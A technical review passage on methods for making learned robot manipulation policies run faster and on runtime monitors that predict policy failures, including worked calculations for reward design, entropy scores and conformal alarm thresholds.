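Kim and colleagues compared RACE with SAIL in simulation after restoring the torque limits that SAIL's original tests had removed. The SAIL group supplied its own results for the comparison.

| Task | SAIL with torque limits | RACE |
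|---|---|---|
| Lift | 93%, 2.52 | 99.5%, 2.07 |
| Can | 89%, 1.97 | 96.5%, 1.81 |
| Square | 75%, 1.62 | 80.5%, 1.82 |
| Hanging up a tool | 61%, 0.94 | 71.5%, 2.05 |

The torque limits cut SAIL's speed-up on Lift from 3.98 to 2.52. On the tool task, SAIL was slower than the demonstrations, while RACE was twice as fast and succeeded more often. This is surprising because RACE doesn't identify delicate phases. One explanation is that many phases seem delicate only because the hand lags behind its target, so better tracking makes it safe to go faster.

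A real-robot result in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* supports this explanation. A policy trained at the original pace folded a towel in 4 of 30 attempts with a conventional controller. The same policy succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts and finished sooner with a controller that plans within the arm's limits, much as RACE does.

Speed can even make a task possible. Kim's group had an arm pick juice packs off a moving conveyor belt. The policy succeeded in 3% of attempts at its original rate, 27% with its actions played three times as fast, and 63% with RACE. When the belt ran 2.5 times as fast, RACE still succeeded 53% of the time, and the other two methods never did.

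These controllers plan around the arm's limits but not the object's. Their constraints don't include the grip on the object, so the half-kilogram bottle that slipped at a speed factor of 3 would still slip.

### Adding a speed-setter to a finished policy

Retraining is expensive for large policies, and an installer may not have the original demonstrations. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SPEEDTUNING*, leave the policy unchanged and train a small second network to set its speed. The network learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries different speeds and adjusts its choices to earn more reward. If v is the chosen speed factor, each step earns

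reward = α × v^β + task reward

The task reward is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The constant α sets how much speed matters compared with success.

The exponent β matters more than it might seem. Suppose a task takes L steps at the original speed and ends on completion. At a constant speed factor v, it takes L/v steps, so the total reward for speed is

α × v^β × L / v = α × L × v^(β − 1)

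This total increases with speed only when β is above 1. At β = 1 it is the same at every speed, and at β = 0 a slower robot earns more because it collects the reward for more steps. In training, later rewards also count for less, which somewhat favors finishing early. The calculation fits the paper's simulated tests, where β = 2 gave the best combination of speed and success, β = 1 gave less acceleration, and β = 0 made training less stable.

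The learning algorithm, Rainbow DQN, estimates the total future reward for each speed on a fixed list and selects the speed with the highest estimate. It repeats this every 10 steps, using recent camera images and joint positions, and receives no labels marking which phases are delicate. When pouring almonds, the robot learned to open the lid and pick up the can quickly, slow down to pour, and speed up again to put the can back. The task took about 200 steps instead of 500.

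The speed-up exceeded a factor of 2.4 on all six tasks, three of them on real robots. But the robot has to practise at speeds that may be too high, so it may drop or spill things while learning. Practice is also slow. Yuan and colleagues stopped the real-world training before the network had finished improving, and suggest this as a reason for the slightly lower success rates on the real robots.

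*Speedup Patch* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoids the practice by learning entirely from existing demonstrations. It first trains a world model, a small network that predicts the arm's future positions from its current position and a list of actions. For each recorded chunk of actions, the model predicts where the hand would go at the original speed and at several higher speeds. If a faster path strays from the original by more than a set distance, that speed gets a large penalty. Otherwise, it gets a reward equal to the speed factor. A second network, the scheduler, learns from these rewards and penalties to choose a speed for each new chunk.

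The penalty has to outweigh anything the robot could gain later by breaking the rule. If K is the highest speed factor and γ is the discount factor, a penalty above γ × K / (1 − γ) is large enough. With K = 4 and γ = 0.99, this threshold is 396.

On a real two-armed robot, the researchers ran 30 attempts at each of three tasks, using a large VLA called π0.5.

| Method | Successes | Realised speed-up |
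|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 53 of 90 | 1 |
| Fixed speed factor of 2 | 51 of 90 | 1.61 |
| Fixed speed factor of 3 | 32 of 90 | 2.19 |
| DemoSpeedup | 54 of 90 | 2.07 |
| Speedup Patch | 55 of 90 | 2.17 |

Varying the pace produced 23 more successes than a fixed speedup factor of 3, at nearly the same actual speed. DemoSpeedup and Speedup Patch performed about equally well here. In simulated tests with the same VLA, however, DemoSpeedup required training 4 billion parameters for 20 hours, while Speedup Patch required training about 5 million for 2 hours and added a millisecond to each prediction.

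Wu and colleagues prove that a scheduler never lowers the success rate if each chunk it speeds up leaves success at least as likely as the original chunk would. The working system checks only how far the hand strays from its path, so the proof doesn't cover it. In their simulations, attempts with more large deviations failed more often, so deviation is a useful proxy for risk. But a cup of coffee can spill even when the hand follows its path perfectly. The world model was also trained only on recordings at the original speed, so it may be least accurate at the faster speeds it is used to check.

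### Making speed an input

A policy can also learn many speeds and take the desired one as an input. Jing and colleagues trained TempoVLA this way on seven speeds. At deployment, a separate vision-language model selects a speed based on the current scene. This design suits workplaces where a safety rule slows the robot near people, because the policy has at least been trained at reduced speeds.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose the speed differently in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, a policy that the company GigaAI released on 1 December for robots with multi-fingered hands. The policy always predicts 32 future targets. For a speed factor of 2, it trains on every second recorded target, so the 32 targets cover twice as much of the demonstration. It trains on several speeds, each with its own label.

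Before each chunk, the policy produces one candidate motion for each available speed. A selector then compares the candidates, which would be impossible if it used the scene alone. The simple version picks the fastest candidate whose movements and grip changes stay within preset limits. A more complex version also uses the instruction, the positions of the objects and the goal, and recent speeds, and it outputs a speed and a confidence score. If the confidence is too low, the robot keeps its previous speed.

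That last rule prevents erratic changes of pace, but it is a poor safeguard because the speed of the previous chunk doesn't indicate what speed is right for the new situation. If a robot's confidence drops while it is crossing open space at full speed, it will continue at full speed. Slowing down wouldn't always be safe either, as the half-speed failures in ParcelStow showed.

GigaAI describes its speed-up as substantial, with "limited loss in reliability". Its main real-world result, a 65% success rate over four tasks with 20 trials each, was measured at the policy's nominal speed, so it doesn't show how much the speed-up reduces reliability. Google DeepMind reports a 96% success rate for the humanoid Apollo 2, but an installer would also need the cycle time to calculate successes per hour. A company's speed and reliability figures help in choosing a speed only if both come from the same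 attempts.

### Delicate is not the same as unfamiliar

All these methods can slow a robot down at the right moment in a task it has learned, but none is designed to detect that a situation is new. Suppose someone replaces the plastic cups with tall wine glasses. DemoSpeedup fixed its pace during training, from recordings of plastic cups. SAIL uses the same policy to label critical motion and predict actions, so an unfamiliar glass can cause errors in both. RACE calculates what the motors can do, which is the same for a glass as for a cup. The scheduler in Speedup Patch receives the arm's state and the planned actions but no images, so it would choose the same speed for the same plan whatever was on the table.

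SpeedTuning uses images, and removing them sharply lowered its success rate. But it learned how to use them by practising the task, and that training doesn't teach it to respond sensibly to objects it never practised with.

Some of the signals, such as the distance between the hand and its target, could still help to detect trouble. SAIL uses this distance only to decide whether to follow the old plan, not to slow down or raise an alarm. The distance would also stay small if the arm tracked its target perfectly while approaching a wine glass.

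Entropy is harder to interpret. In a recorded demonstration, widely spread predictions suggest that many motions would work, so DemoSpeedup speeds up those parts. When a robot faces an unfamiliar glass, the same spread could mean that the policy has no good prediction. A robot that applied the entropy rule while running might then speed up when it should stop.

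## Warning signs that a policy is likely to fail

A useful failure score must rise when a robot encounters an unfamiliar object, such as a wine glass when it has only learned to stack plastic cups, but stay low when its predictions vary only because many paths would work. Researchers have tried comparing camera images with those from past successes, comparing several predictions for the same view, training a classifier on the policy's internal activity, and forecasting how the attempt will go. Each method beats guessing in some tests but misses certain kinds of failure.

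### Unfamiliar images

The most obvious warning sign is an image unlike those from successful attempts. Comparing raw pixels works poorly, because a shadow changes thousands of them without affecting the task. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the outputs of the policy's image encoder, which condenses each image into 64 to 512 numbers. The encoder is trained together with the policy, so it tends to drop details that don't matter for the next action.

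To measure how unfamiliar such a list is, they use random network distillation, which needs two small neural networks. The target network has random parameters that never change, so its outputs are meaningless but repeatable. Training adjusts the other network, the predictor, until it reproduces those outputs on views from successful attempts. The score is the distance between the two outputs:

unfamiliarity = |predictor(features) − target(features)|

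The two networks give similar outputs on familiar views because the predictor was trained to match the target on views like them. Its training included nothing like a wine glass, so the outputs usually differ when one is in view. A single unfamiliar view rarely makes an attempt fail, so the monitor adds up the scores from a window of recent predictions.

The method can be trained without examples of failure. Römer's group trained it on 50 successful attempts per simulated task and 10 per real one. Each prediction takes only about 0.25 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, according to Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*.

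Its weakness is that it measures novelty rather than difficulty. Over five tasks, it caught 89% of failures but also flagged 55% of successful attempts. It can also miss problems caused by speed. Four of the five policies took in only one moment at a time, and it is hard to tell how fast the arm is moving from a single moment. A sped-up arm would probably look familiar until it had already strayed from its usual positions.

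### Disagreement between predictions

Diffusion and flow policies start from random numbers, so a monitor can draw many predictions for the same view and compare them. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a misleading warning sign when there are two good actions.

Suppose a cup is in the gripper's way, at sideways position 0, and the gripper could pass it equally well on the left or the right. The monitor draws eight predictions of the gripper's sideways position as it passes the cup.

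| Situation | Predicted positions (cm) | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the left is open | −10 eight times | 0 | 0 bits |
| Left and right both work | −10 four times, 10 four times | 100 | 1 bit |
| No clear plan | −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 21 | 3 bits |

The variance is almost five times as high for the harmless choice between left and right as for the muddled predictions, several of which would hit the cup. Entropy gets the order right. The monitor sorts the positions into bins, here 2 centimetres wide, and computes

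entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of predictions in each bin. Two equally full bins give 1 bit however far apart they are, and eight give 3 bits.

FIPER, the monitor that Römer and colleagues built, calculates this entropy separately for each future step in the action chunk and adds up the results. This took only 30 to 256 predictions, while binning whole chunks would require far too many samples. The monitor uses gripper positions because predictions with different joint angles can still put the gripper in the same place.

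Agia takes a different approach in Sentinel, a monitor that compares each chunk with the one before it. If the policy predicts 16 actions and the robot executes 8, the other 8 cover the same moments as the first half of the next chunk. In a steady attempt, the two versions should agree. Sentinel's consistency score, STAC, draws many samples of both chunks and measures a statistical distance between the two sets over the shared steps. One common choice uses a similarity k that equals 1 for identical motions and approaches 0 for very different ones:

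distance² = average k within the old set + average k within the new set − 2 × average k between the sets

If both sets follow the same distribution, the terms roughly cancel and the distance is close to zero. STAC adds up these distances over the attempt to detect erratic behaviour. A robot can also move consistently without advancing the task, so Sentinel adds a vision-language model that checks for progress.

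STAC also has trouble when there are two good actions. Before the gripper reaches the cup, half of the predictions go left and half go right. Once it has drifted slightly to the left, they all go left. The two sets of predictions now differ, so the score rises although nothing is wrong. In the three simulated tasks used by Römer's group, which all allow several strategies, STAC caught 9% to 49% of failures. Entropy caught 76% to 99% but raised more false alarms.

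Old and new action chunks agreed less at higher speeds in simulator tests by Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues, so an alarm threshold tuned for the original speed would probably cause more false alarms at double speed.

Sampling also slows the policy down. *SAFE* (2025) reports that drawing 10 predictions instead of one made two VLAs 1.5 and 2.2 times slower. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay by comparing the chunk that the robot is about to use with the unused part of the previous chunk. It divides the mismatch by the distance that the gripper covers in the steps that both chunks share, because an error of 4 millimetres matters more in a slow insertion than in a fast carry. If a faster policy moved the gripper twice as far in each step and the mismatch also doubled, the score would stay the same. The planned motion sometimes changes in successful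 runs too, so the monitor smooths the score heavily. After a sudden jump in the raw score, the smoothed score takes about seven predictions to move halfway to the new level.

Comparing a policy's sampled predictions cannot reveal an error that all of them share. If eight sampled predictions all specify the same motion into a wine glass, their entropy is zero because they agree.

### Why FIPER requires both signals

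A harmless change such as a new tablecloth can make the images unfamiliar, and varied demonstrations can make the policy's predictions spread out (high entropy) even in a normal attempt. FIPER therefore raises an alarm only when unfamiliarity and entropy both exceed their thresholds, which it sets from successful attempts using conformal prediction or a simpler rule. In its main results, the thresholds also change over the course of an attempt, so entropy that is normal while the robot carries an object doesn't count as a warning at that stage.

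Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table. To provoke failures, they changed conditions such as block size or the rope's starting position.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | 89% | 45% | 67% | 0.18 |
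| Action entropy | 92% | 56% | 74% | 0.25 |
| FIPER (both) | 92% | 65% | 78% | 0.30 |
| STAC | 52% | 83% | 68% | 0.42 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the previous two columns. The time of alarm is given as a fraction of the longest permitted attempt and covers only the failures the monitor caught.

FIPER, which requires both signals before raising an alarm, caught as many failures as entropy alone, slightly later but with fewer false alarms. When either signal could raise the alarm, the monitor caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successes, which makes it nearly useless.

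The results are probably somewhat optimistic. For every method, the group chose the window length and threshold type that worked best on these same tasks, and each real task had only 20 test attempts. The thresholds behind the 92% also lack the guarantee on false alarms that conformal prediction can provide. With thresholds that have this guarantee, FIPER caught 72% of failures, raised no alarm on 84% of successes, and gave its alarms about halfway through the attempt. On a policy that would succeed in 90 of 100 attempts, the version behind the 92% would catch about 9 of the 10 failures but also interrupt about 32 of the successes.

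### Disagreement between two copies of a policy

Entropy does not distinguish variety in the demonstrations from gaps in what the policy has learned. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, separate the two by fine-tuning one pretrained policy twice on the same data, shuffled differently each time. The two copies learn nearly the same behaviour where data are plentiful, but extrapolate differently where there are none.

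Comparing the finished motions would bring back the old problem, because one copy might go left and the other right by chance. Their score, velocity-field disagreement or VFD, compares the velocities with which a flow policy turns random numbers into a motion. At each refinement step, both copies receive the same half-finished motion, and the monitor measures how differently they would change it:

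disagreement = average of s / (1 − s) × |velocity₁ − velocity₂|²

Here s runs from 0 (random numbers) towards 1 (the finished motion). The weight is 0.11 at s = 0.1 and 9 at s = 0.9, so late disagreement counts far more. The weighting comes from a proof that when the velocity fields are exact, the corresponding integral equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If both copies have learned that left and right are equally good, their velocities match and the score stays low.

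VFD averaged 72% balanced accuracy across two simulated benchmarks and a set of real tasks with unfamiliar objects in the background, compared with 64% for the next-best method. It correctly raised no alarm on 81% of successful attempts, compared with 58% and 54% for two monitors that detect unfamiliar images. These averages imply that VFD caught only about 63% of failures, while the next-best method caught roughly 70%, so VFD's advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms.

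It is also one of the slower signals to compute. On the real robot, it added 89 milliseconds to each prediction, which could cause failures at high speed if the robot waited for the monitor before each chunk. Replacing the second copy with a slightly perturbed version of the first, and comparing the two only once per prediction, cut the delay to 29 milliseconds but lowered balanced accuracy on the real tasks from 73% to 68%. Using four copies raised balanced accuracy to 78% but added 251 milliseconds.

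Two copies of a policy trained on the same recordings also inherit the same flaws from them. For example, if both learned to allow for the hand's lag at the original speed, they could agree closely until the robot misses a grasp at triple speed.

### A classifier trained on successes and failures

*SAFE* describes a monitor that, unlike the scores discussed so far, learns from failed attempts. A small network takes the features from the last layer of a VLA, just before the model converts them into motion, and outputs a failure score. Each training attempt needs only one label, success or failure, so nobody has to mark when the attempt went wrong.

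The researchers tried two designs. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network that considers each moment separately and gives it a value between 0 and 1. The failure score s_t is the running total of these values after t predictions, and training minimises

- Σ (t − s_t) over a failed attempt
- Σ s_t over a successful attempt

The total can be at most t after t predictions, so training pushes the score up in failures and down in successes. If the values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the running totals are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. The loss is 0.8 + 1.3 + 1.4 = 3.5 if the attempt failed and 0.2 + 0.7 + 1.6 = 2.5 if it succeeded.

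A running total can't fall when the robot recovers. It also depends on the number of predictions, so a policy that needed twice as many at half speed would get twice the score from the same values.

The other design is an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one moment to the next. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 that can go down as well as up. Its loss is the usual cross-entropy, with y = 1 for a failed attempt and y = 0 for a successful one:

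loss = −Σ [y × log(s_t) + (1 − y) × log(1 − s_t)]

In a failed attempt, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds 2.3. Both networks have one or two layers, train in under a minute, and add less than a millisecond to each prediction.

The researchers kept some tasks out of the monitor's training to test whether it works on new ones. They used four combinations of a VLA and a simulated benchmark. In one benchmark, successful attempts ended early and failed ones ran until the time limit, so a monitor could have scored perfectly just by counting seconds. To prevent this, they cut every attempt to the length of the shortest one for its task. The table shows the average AUROC.

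| Monitor | Tasks seen in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, MLP | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Distance to stored examples | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Random network distillation | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| STAC with 10 samples | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Token probabilities and entropies | 0.48–0.56 | 0.54–0.62 |

The token scores use the probabilities that some VLAs assign to each piece of motion they generate. These scores did little better than guessing, perhaps because the probabilities also drop when several actions are equally good. The token scores' averages cover only the two settings in which the VLA generates tokens, but the MLP averaged 0.77 on the same two, so the difference in settings does not explain the gap. STAC's averages cover three settings.

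Random network distillation did badly on unseen tasks, even though the researchers trained one pair of networks on successes and another on failures and used the difference between their scores. Training on failures is evidently not enough if the method mostly memorises the tasks it has seen.

SAFE's four-point lead over the method that uses stored examples is less certain. That simpler method measures whether the current features are closer to those from past failures or past successes. Most of the lead comes from one benchmark, in which the researchers held out a single task per robot, and the simpler method did better in another setting. SAFE's results also varied by 5 to 12 points depending on which tasks the researchers held out.

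On a real arm with 13 tasks, the MLP's AUROC fell from 0.87 on seen tasks to 0.64 on unseen ones. The AUROC of random network distillation fell from 0.62 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. In simulation, one of the VLAs tended to fail in the same way whatever the task, with the arm drifting into strange poses outside the camera's view, which a classifier can recognise on any task. The real failures were more varied. An installer shouldn't expect the AUROC of 0.78 from simulation when a real robot is given a new task.

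### Forecasting the rest of the attempt

Some failures involve nothing strange at all. The robot hesitates over a cup until its time runs out. Bhardwaj and colleagues look for such failures with a progress probe, a linear formula that estimates from a VLA's internal activity how much of the task remains. They train it only on successful demonstrations. At time t in a demonstration of length T, the correct answer is 1 − t/T. During an attempt, the monitor compares the estimate with the share that should remain, given the average duration μ of the demonstrations:

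failure score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

If a task normally takes 20 seconds, 25% of it normally remains after 15 seconds. If the probe estimates at that point that 60% remains, the score is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. On six real tasks, the monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.78. Running it takes almost no extra computation, because the policy computes the internal activity anyway.

This score depends on speed. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.2 and the robot runs the same 20-second task at half speed. After 8 seconds of a successful attempt, 80% of the task remains instead of the expected 60%, so every successful attempt soon raises an alarm. Suppose instead that the robot runs at double speed and gets stuck when 60% of the task is done. That happens after 6 seconds, but the score doesn't reach 0.2 until 16 seconds into the attempt. By then the robot has been stuck for 10 seconds, compared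 with 4 at the original speed. Dividing μ by the realised speed-up would largely fix both problems, but someone could forget to do it.

In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) forecast what the robot's next actions will lead to. A gripper next to a cup may look fine in the image even though the chunk of actions it is about to execute will knock the cup over. They first train a detector on camera images from successful and failed attempts. The detector compresses each image into a short representation and converts that into a risk between 0 and 1. It is trained to output 0 throughout a successful attempt and a risk that rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one.

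ReAP then trains a second network to predict the next representation from the current one and the proposed actions. The detector converts this prediction into a risk as well, and ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk exceeds its threshold.

The forecast alone gave only slightly earlier warnings than the detector alone, but using both gave a larger gain. In simulated tasks with OpenVLA, the average alarm came 45% of the way through a failed attempt with the detector alone, 41% with the forecast alone and 33% with both, counting a missed failure as 100%. For another VLA, the figures were 47%, 46% and 40%. Part of the gain from using both must come from having two chances to raise the alarm, although balanced accuracy also improved by about 3 points over the detector alone for each VLA.

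A forecast can be wrong when the robot moves differently from how it moved in training. If all the training attempts ran at the original speed, the network has learned only what the actions do at that speed. At triple speed, the same actions may make a bottle slip out of the gripper, but the forecast would still show the bottle being carried.

### Judging a task before starting

VFD can help identify tasks that are too hard before the arm moves, because it needs only a view and an instruction. Römer and colleagues computed it from the starting images of ten simulated tasks and compared the ranking with the actual success rates. The rank correlation was −0.71, −0.53 and −0.44 for three policies, where −1 would mean that more disagreement always went with less success. These correlations are strong enough to help decide which tasks need more demonstrations, but too weak to approve an individual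 attempt. Römer and colleagues also note that a task may look simple and still involve difficult contact.

Images can't show what a robot's hardware can do. In *iAm.md*, Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026) describe the hardware in a text file for a language-model agent that writes robot programs. The file lists the robot's structure, sensors, limits and software functions, and marks as unknown anything that hasn't been established. The file for their simulated robot includes a note that a successful command to close the gripper doesn't prove the gripper is holding anything, because no sensor can confirm it. Before writing a program, the agent checks the request against the file and a map of nearby objects. If something essential is missing, it reports the task as blocked.

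In the main test, the agent had to write a program that picks up a drink can and puts it on a sofa. With the file, 4 of its 10 grasps succeeded and it finished in 50 minutes. Without the file, none of its 19 grasps succeeded before the 110-minute limit. Each condition was simulated only once, and the grasps within a run largely depend on the same program, so the effective sample size is closer to two than to 29. The test measured whether the file helps an agent write a working program. It didn't compare the agent's predictions with what the robot could do, which would require a good number of tasks the robot can't do.

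Still, it is sensible to list what is unknown about a policy, including how it performs at untested speeds. An entry such as "stacks these cups nine times in ten at a speed factor of 1, unknown at 2" would stop an agent from assuming that the faster setting works.

### Is it worth training on failures?

Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should learn from failed attempts. Those who avoid using failure data argue that real failures break things, and that nobody can record every way a robot might fail. For example, a classifier trained on dropped cups may not detect a cable caught on the gripper.

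Seligmann and colleagues make the best practical case for this side, because their monitor needs little compute and no failure data. It combines the single-chunk consistency score with a measure of how far the VLA's last-layer features lie from those in the training data, relative to their normal variation. Across six real tasks and two VLAs, with about 80 attempts each, it often did better than methods that draw 32 samples per prediction. Neither signal was enough by itself. On a task with blocks, the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for consistency and 0.73 for feature distance. On a drawer task with the other VLA, consistency scored 0.83 and feature distance 0.90.

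Seligmann's monitor raises an alarm when either signal is high, the same rule that made FIPER flag nearly every success. This rule includes the false alarms from both signals, so it only works if each signal raises few of them, and FIPER's measure of unfamiliar images raised many. Even with Seligmann's signals, the combination scored 0.81 on the blocks, well below consistency alone.

The argument for training monitors on failures is that a VLA constantly meets new objects and instructions, most of them harmless, and a monitor trained only on successes can't learn which ones matter. A comparison in simulation by Bhardwaj and colleagues supports this. They trained monitors on three of six tasks and tested them on the other three, for all 20 possible splits. On the new tasks, SAFE's MLP, which learns from failures, had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.66 for random network distillation and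 0.63 for another novelty detector. When the training data covered all six tasks, the figures were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90 respectively, so training on failures helped much more on new tasks than on familiar ones.

But FIPER's action entropy, which does not learn from failures, reached 0.84 on the same new tasks. Much of SAFE's advantage is therefore specific to the comparison with novelty detection. The fall to 0.64 on the real arm also suggests that learning from failures helps mainly when new failures resemble old ones.

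Measuring a robot's success rate at different speeds already produces hundreds of labelled attempts, usually with plenty of failures at the higher speeds. These attempts could also train a classifier like SAFE's, which makes the need to collect failures less of an obstacle than usual. But if most of the failures come from fast attempts, the classifier may learn to recognise speed instead of signs of failure. The training data should therefore include successes and failures at every speed the robot will use. This is hardest at speeds where the policy rarely fails, and a monitor that needs only successes may be the only practical choice there.

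## Setting the alarm threshold

To use a failure score, someone has to decide how high it must be to interrupt the robot. Guessing this threshold works poorly because the scores have no common scale. For example, SAFE's running total can grow with every prediction, while entropy is measured in bits. Conformal prediction instead sets the threshold from the scores of past successful runs and limits how many future successful runs will trigger an alarm.

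### A threshold from 19 successes

Suppose an installer will accept false alarms on at most 10% of successful attempts at stacking cups. The robot runs with the monitor on and the alarm disconnected until it has succeeded 19 times. For each success, the installer writes down the highest failure score of the whole attempt, then sorts the 19 numbers:

0.08, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.21, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.27, 0.30, 0.31, 0.35, 0.38, 0.41, 0.46, **0.52**, 0.71

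The threshold is the 18th smallest, 0.52, and the alarm sounds whenever the score exceeds it.

This works because, if conditions haven't changed, nothing sets the next successful attempt apart from the other 19. When its highest score is added to the list, that score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places. It exceeds 0.52 only if it lands in one of the top two, which has a 2 in 20 chance, or 10%. This is true however the scores are distributed.

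For n successes and a false-alarm limit α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

### How many successes a limit needs

The strictest threshold available from 19 successes is their highest score, 0.71. A new success exceeds it 1 time in 20, so these scores can't support a false-alarm limit below 5%. In general, n successes can't support a limit below 1/(n + 1), which for 10 successes is 1/11, or about 9%. Römer and colleagues calibrated FIPER on 10 successes for each of its real tasks and averaged their results over limits from 1% to 10%. By this rule, they had enough successes only for the 10% limit.

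The correction from n to n + 1 matters when there are few successes. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits it and uses the ordinary quantile, so it treats its false-alarm level as approximate. With 10 successes, the ordinary 90% quantile is the ninth-smallest score. A new success has a 2 in 11 chance of exceeding that score, so the false-alarm rate is 18% instead of the intended 10%.

Even with the correction, the 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 successes that the installer might have collected. A set may contain unusually low scores and give a threshold that is too low. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives how much the real false-alarm rate varies between sets. If the attempts are independent, the rate's standard deviation is about √(α × (1 − α) / (n + 2)).

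| Successes | Lowest possible limit | Standard deviation at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 8.7 points |
| 19 | 5% | 6.5 points |
| 99 | 1% | 3.0 points |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.9 points |

With 19 successes, there is about an 8% chance that the real false-alarm rate is above 20%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. For a task as short as ParcelStow, collecting that many would take around four hours of successful attempts. If a task takes several minutes and a person has to reset it, an installer will probably have to accept a rougher limit.

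### A threshold that changes during the attempt

A constant threshold must be set above the score at the most uncertain moment of a normal attempt. If the score always rises while the robot sets a cup down, a threshold above that peak will miss a smaller but abnormal rise while the robot is carrying the cup. Many robot monitors, including SAFE, therefore use a time-varying band, which has a separate threshold for each step of the attempt.

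*Foresight* (2026) gives the calculation. At each step t, the average score over the successful attempts is μ_t and the usual spread around it is σ_t. For every success, the installer finds the largest deviation from the average, measured in units of the spread:

R = the maximum over all steps of (score − μ_t) / σ_t

Each success now has a single number R, so the installer can sort these numbers and pick one, q, as before. The threshold at step t is μ_t + q × σ_t. Here is an invented example with q = 2.5.

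| Phase | Average score | Spread | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying the cup | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Setting it down | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

A score of 0.30 raises an alarm while the robot is carrying an object but is normal while it is setting the object down. The band has no lower edge because only high scores are a sign of trouble, as *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) explains.

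The 10% limit holds exactly only if μ_t and σ_t come from different successes than the values of R. Otherwise μ_t and σ_t are fitted to the same attempts that set q, and new attempts will tend to deviate more than those did. Römer's group describes splitting the calibration attempts in two for this reason. Splitting ten successes evenly leaves only five to rank, which raises the lowest possible limit to 1/6, or 17%.

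Setting a 10% limit separately at each step would cause many more false alarms than taking one number per attempt. If a monitor made 20 independent checks with a 10% chance of a false alarm at each, 88% of successful attempts would trigger at least one. Real scores change gradually, so the checks aren't independent and the rate is lower. FIPER's more sensitive thresholds, which have no guarantee, are set step by step in this way.

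### Combining two scores

FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its signals do, so each of its false alarms is also a false alarm for the unfamiliarity signal alone. If that signal flags at most 10% of successes, FIPER also flags at most 10%, however closely the two scores are related.

Some monitors, like the one by Seligmann and colleagues, sound an alarm when either of two scores is too high. False alarms from the two scores can add up, so if each has a limit of 10%, the monitor could flag up to 20% of successes. To keep the total within 10%, an installer can give each score a limit of 5%, which takes at least 19 successes. With exactly 19, each threshold is the highest score on its list, so a single unusual success can set it far too high.

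### Most alarms may still be false

The limit applies only to successful attempts. It doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of failures, because the calculation uses no failed attempts. A monitor that output random numbers could meet the 10% limit while catching only about 10% of failures.

With a 10% limit on false alarms, the chance that an alarm is right can be far below 90%, because it also depends on how often the policy fails. Suppose a policy fails in 5% of 1,000 attempts, and its monitor detects 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successes. The monitor catches 40 of the 50 failures and interrupts 95 of the 950 successes, so only 40 of its 135 alarms, about 30%, are real. *SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring a failure "with nominal confidence 1−α", which is easy to misread as the chance that the robot is failing.

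If p is the failure rate, d the share of failures detected and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The best ACT policy in ParcelStow failed in 9% of attempts at a speed factor of 1.5 and in 47% at a factor of 2. If the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 44% of its alarms would be real at the lower speed and 88% at the higher one. An operator who has learned to ignore alarms at the lower speed could therefore be making a serious mistake by ignoring them at the higher one.

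The right limit also depends on what a false alarm costs. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated this for two policies on simulated robots that stop and start again after every alarm. The policies failed in 11% and 14% of attempts, and the researchers assumed that a reset costs ten times as much as a typical successful attempt. Even if a detector recognised every failure at the first instant, resets would cost more than they saved once false alarms exceeded 2.0% to 3.3% of successes. By the 1/(n + 1) rule, setting a 2% limit takes at least 49 successes.

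### Why a new speed needs a new threshold

The argument about the 20 places assumes that the new attempt could just as well have been one of the original 19. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that the attempts were equally likely to occur in any order. The assumption fails when conditions change between calibration and use. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists several such changes, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and different operator behaviour.

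The false-alarm rate can be well above the chosen limit. FIPER's false-alarm limits averaged 5.5%, but with the time-varying band it raised false alarms on 16% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between test and calibration conditions, and suggest that larger calibration sets kept separate from the training data might also help. In *RESCUE*, a SAFE-style monitor with a threshold chosen for 5% false alarms had a false-alarm rate of 26.5% on held-out tasks.

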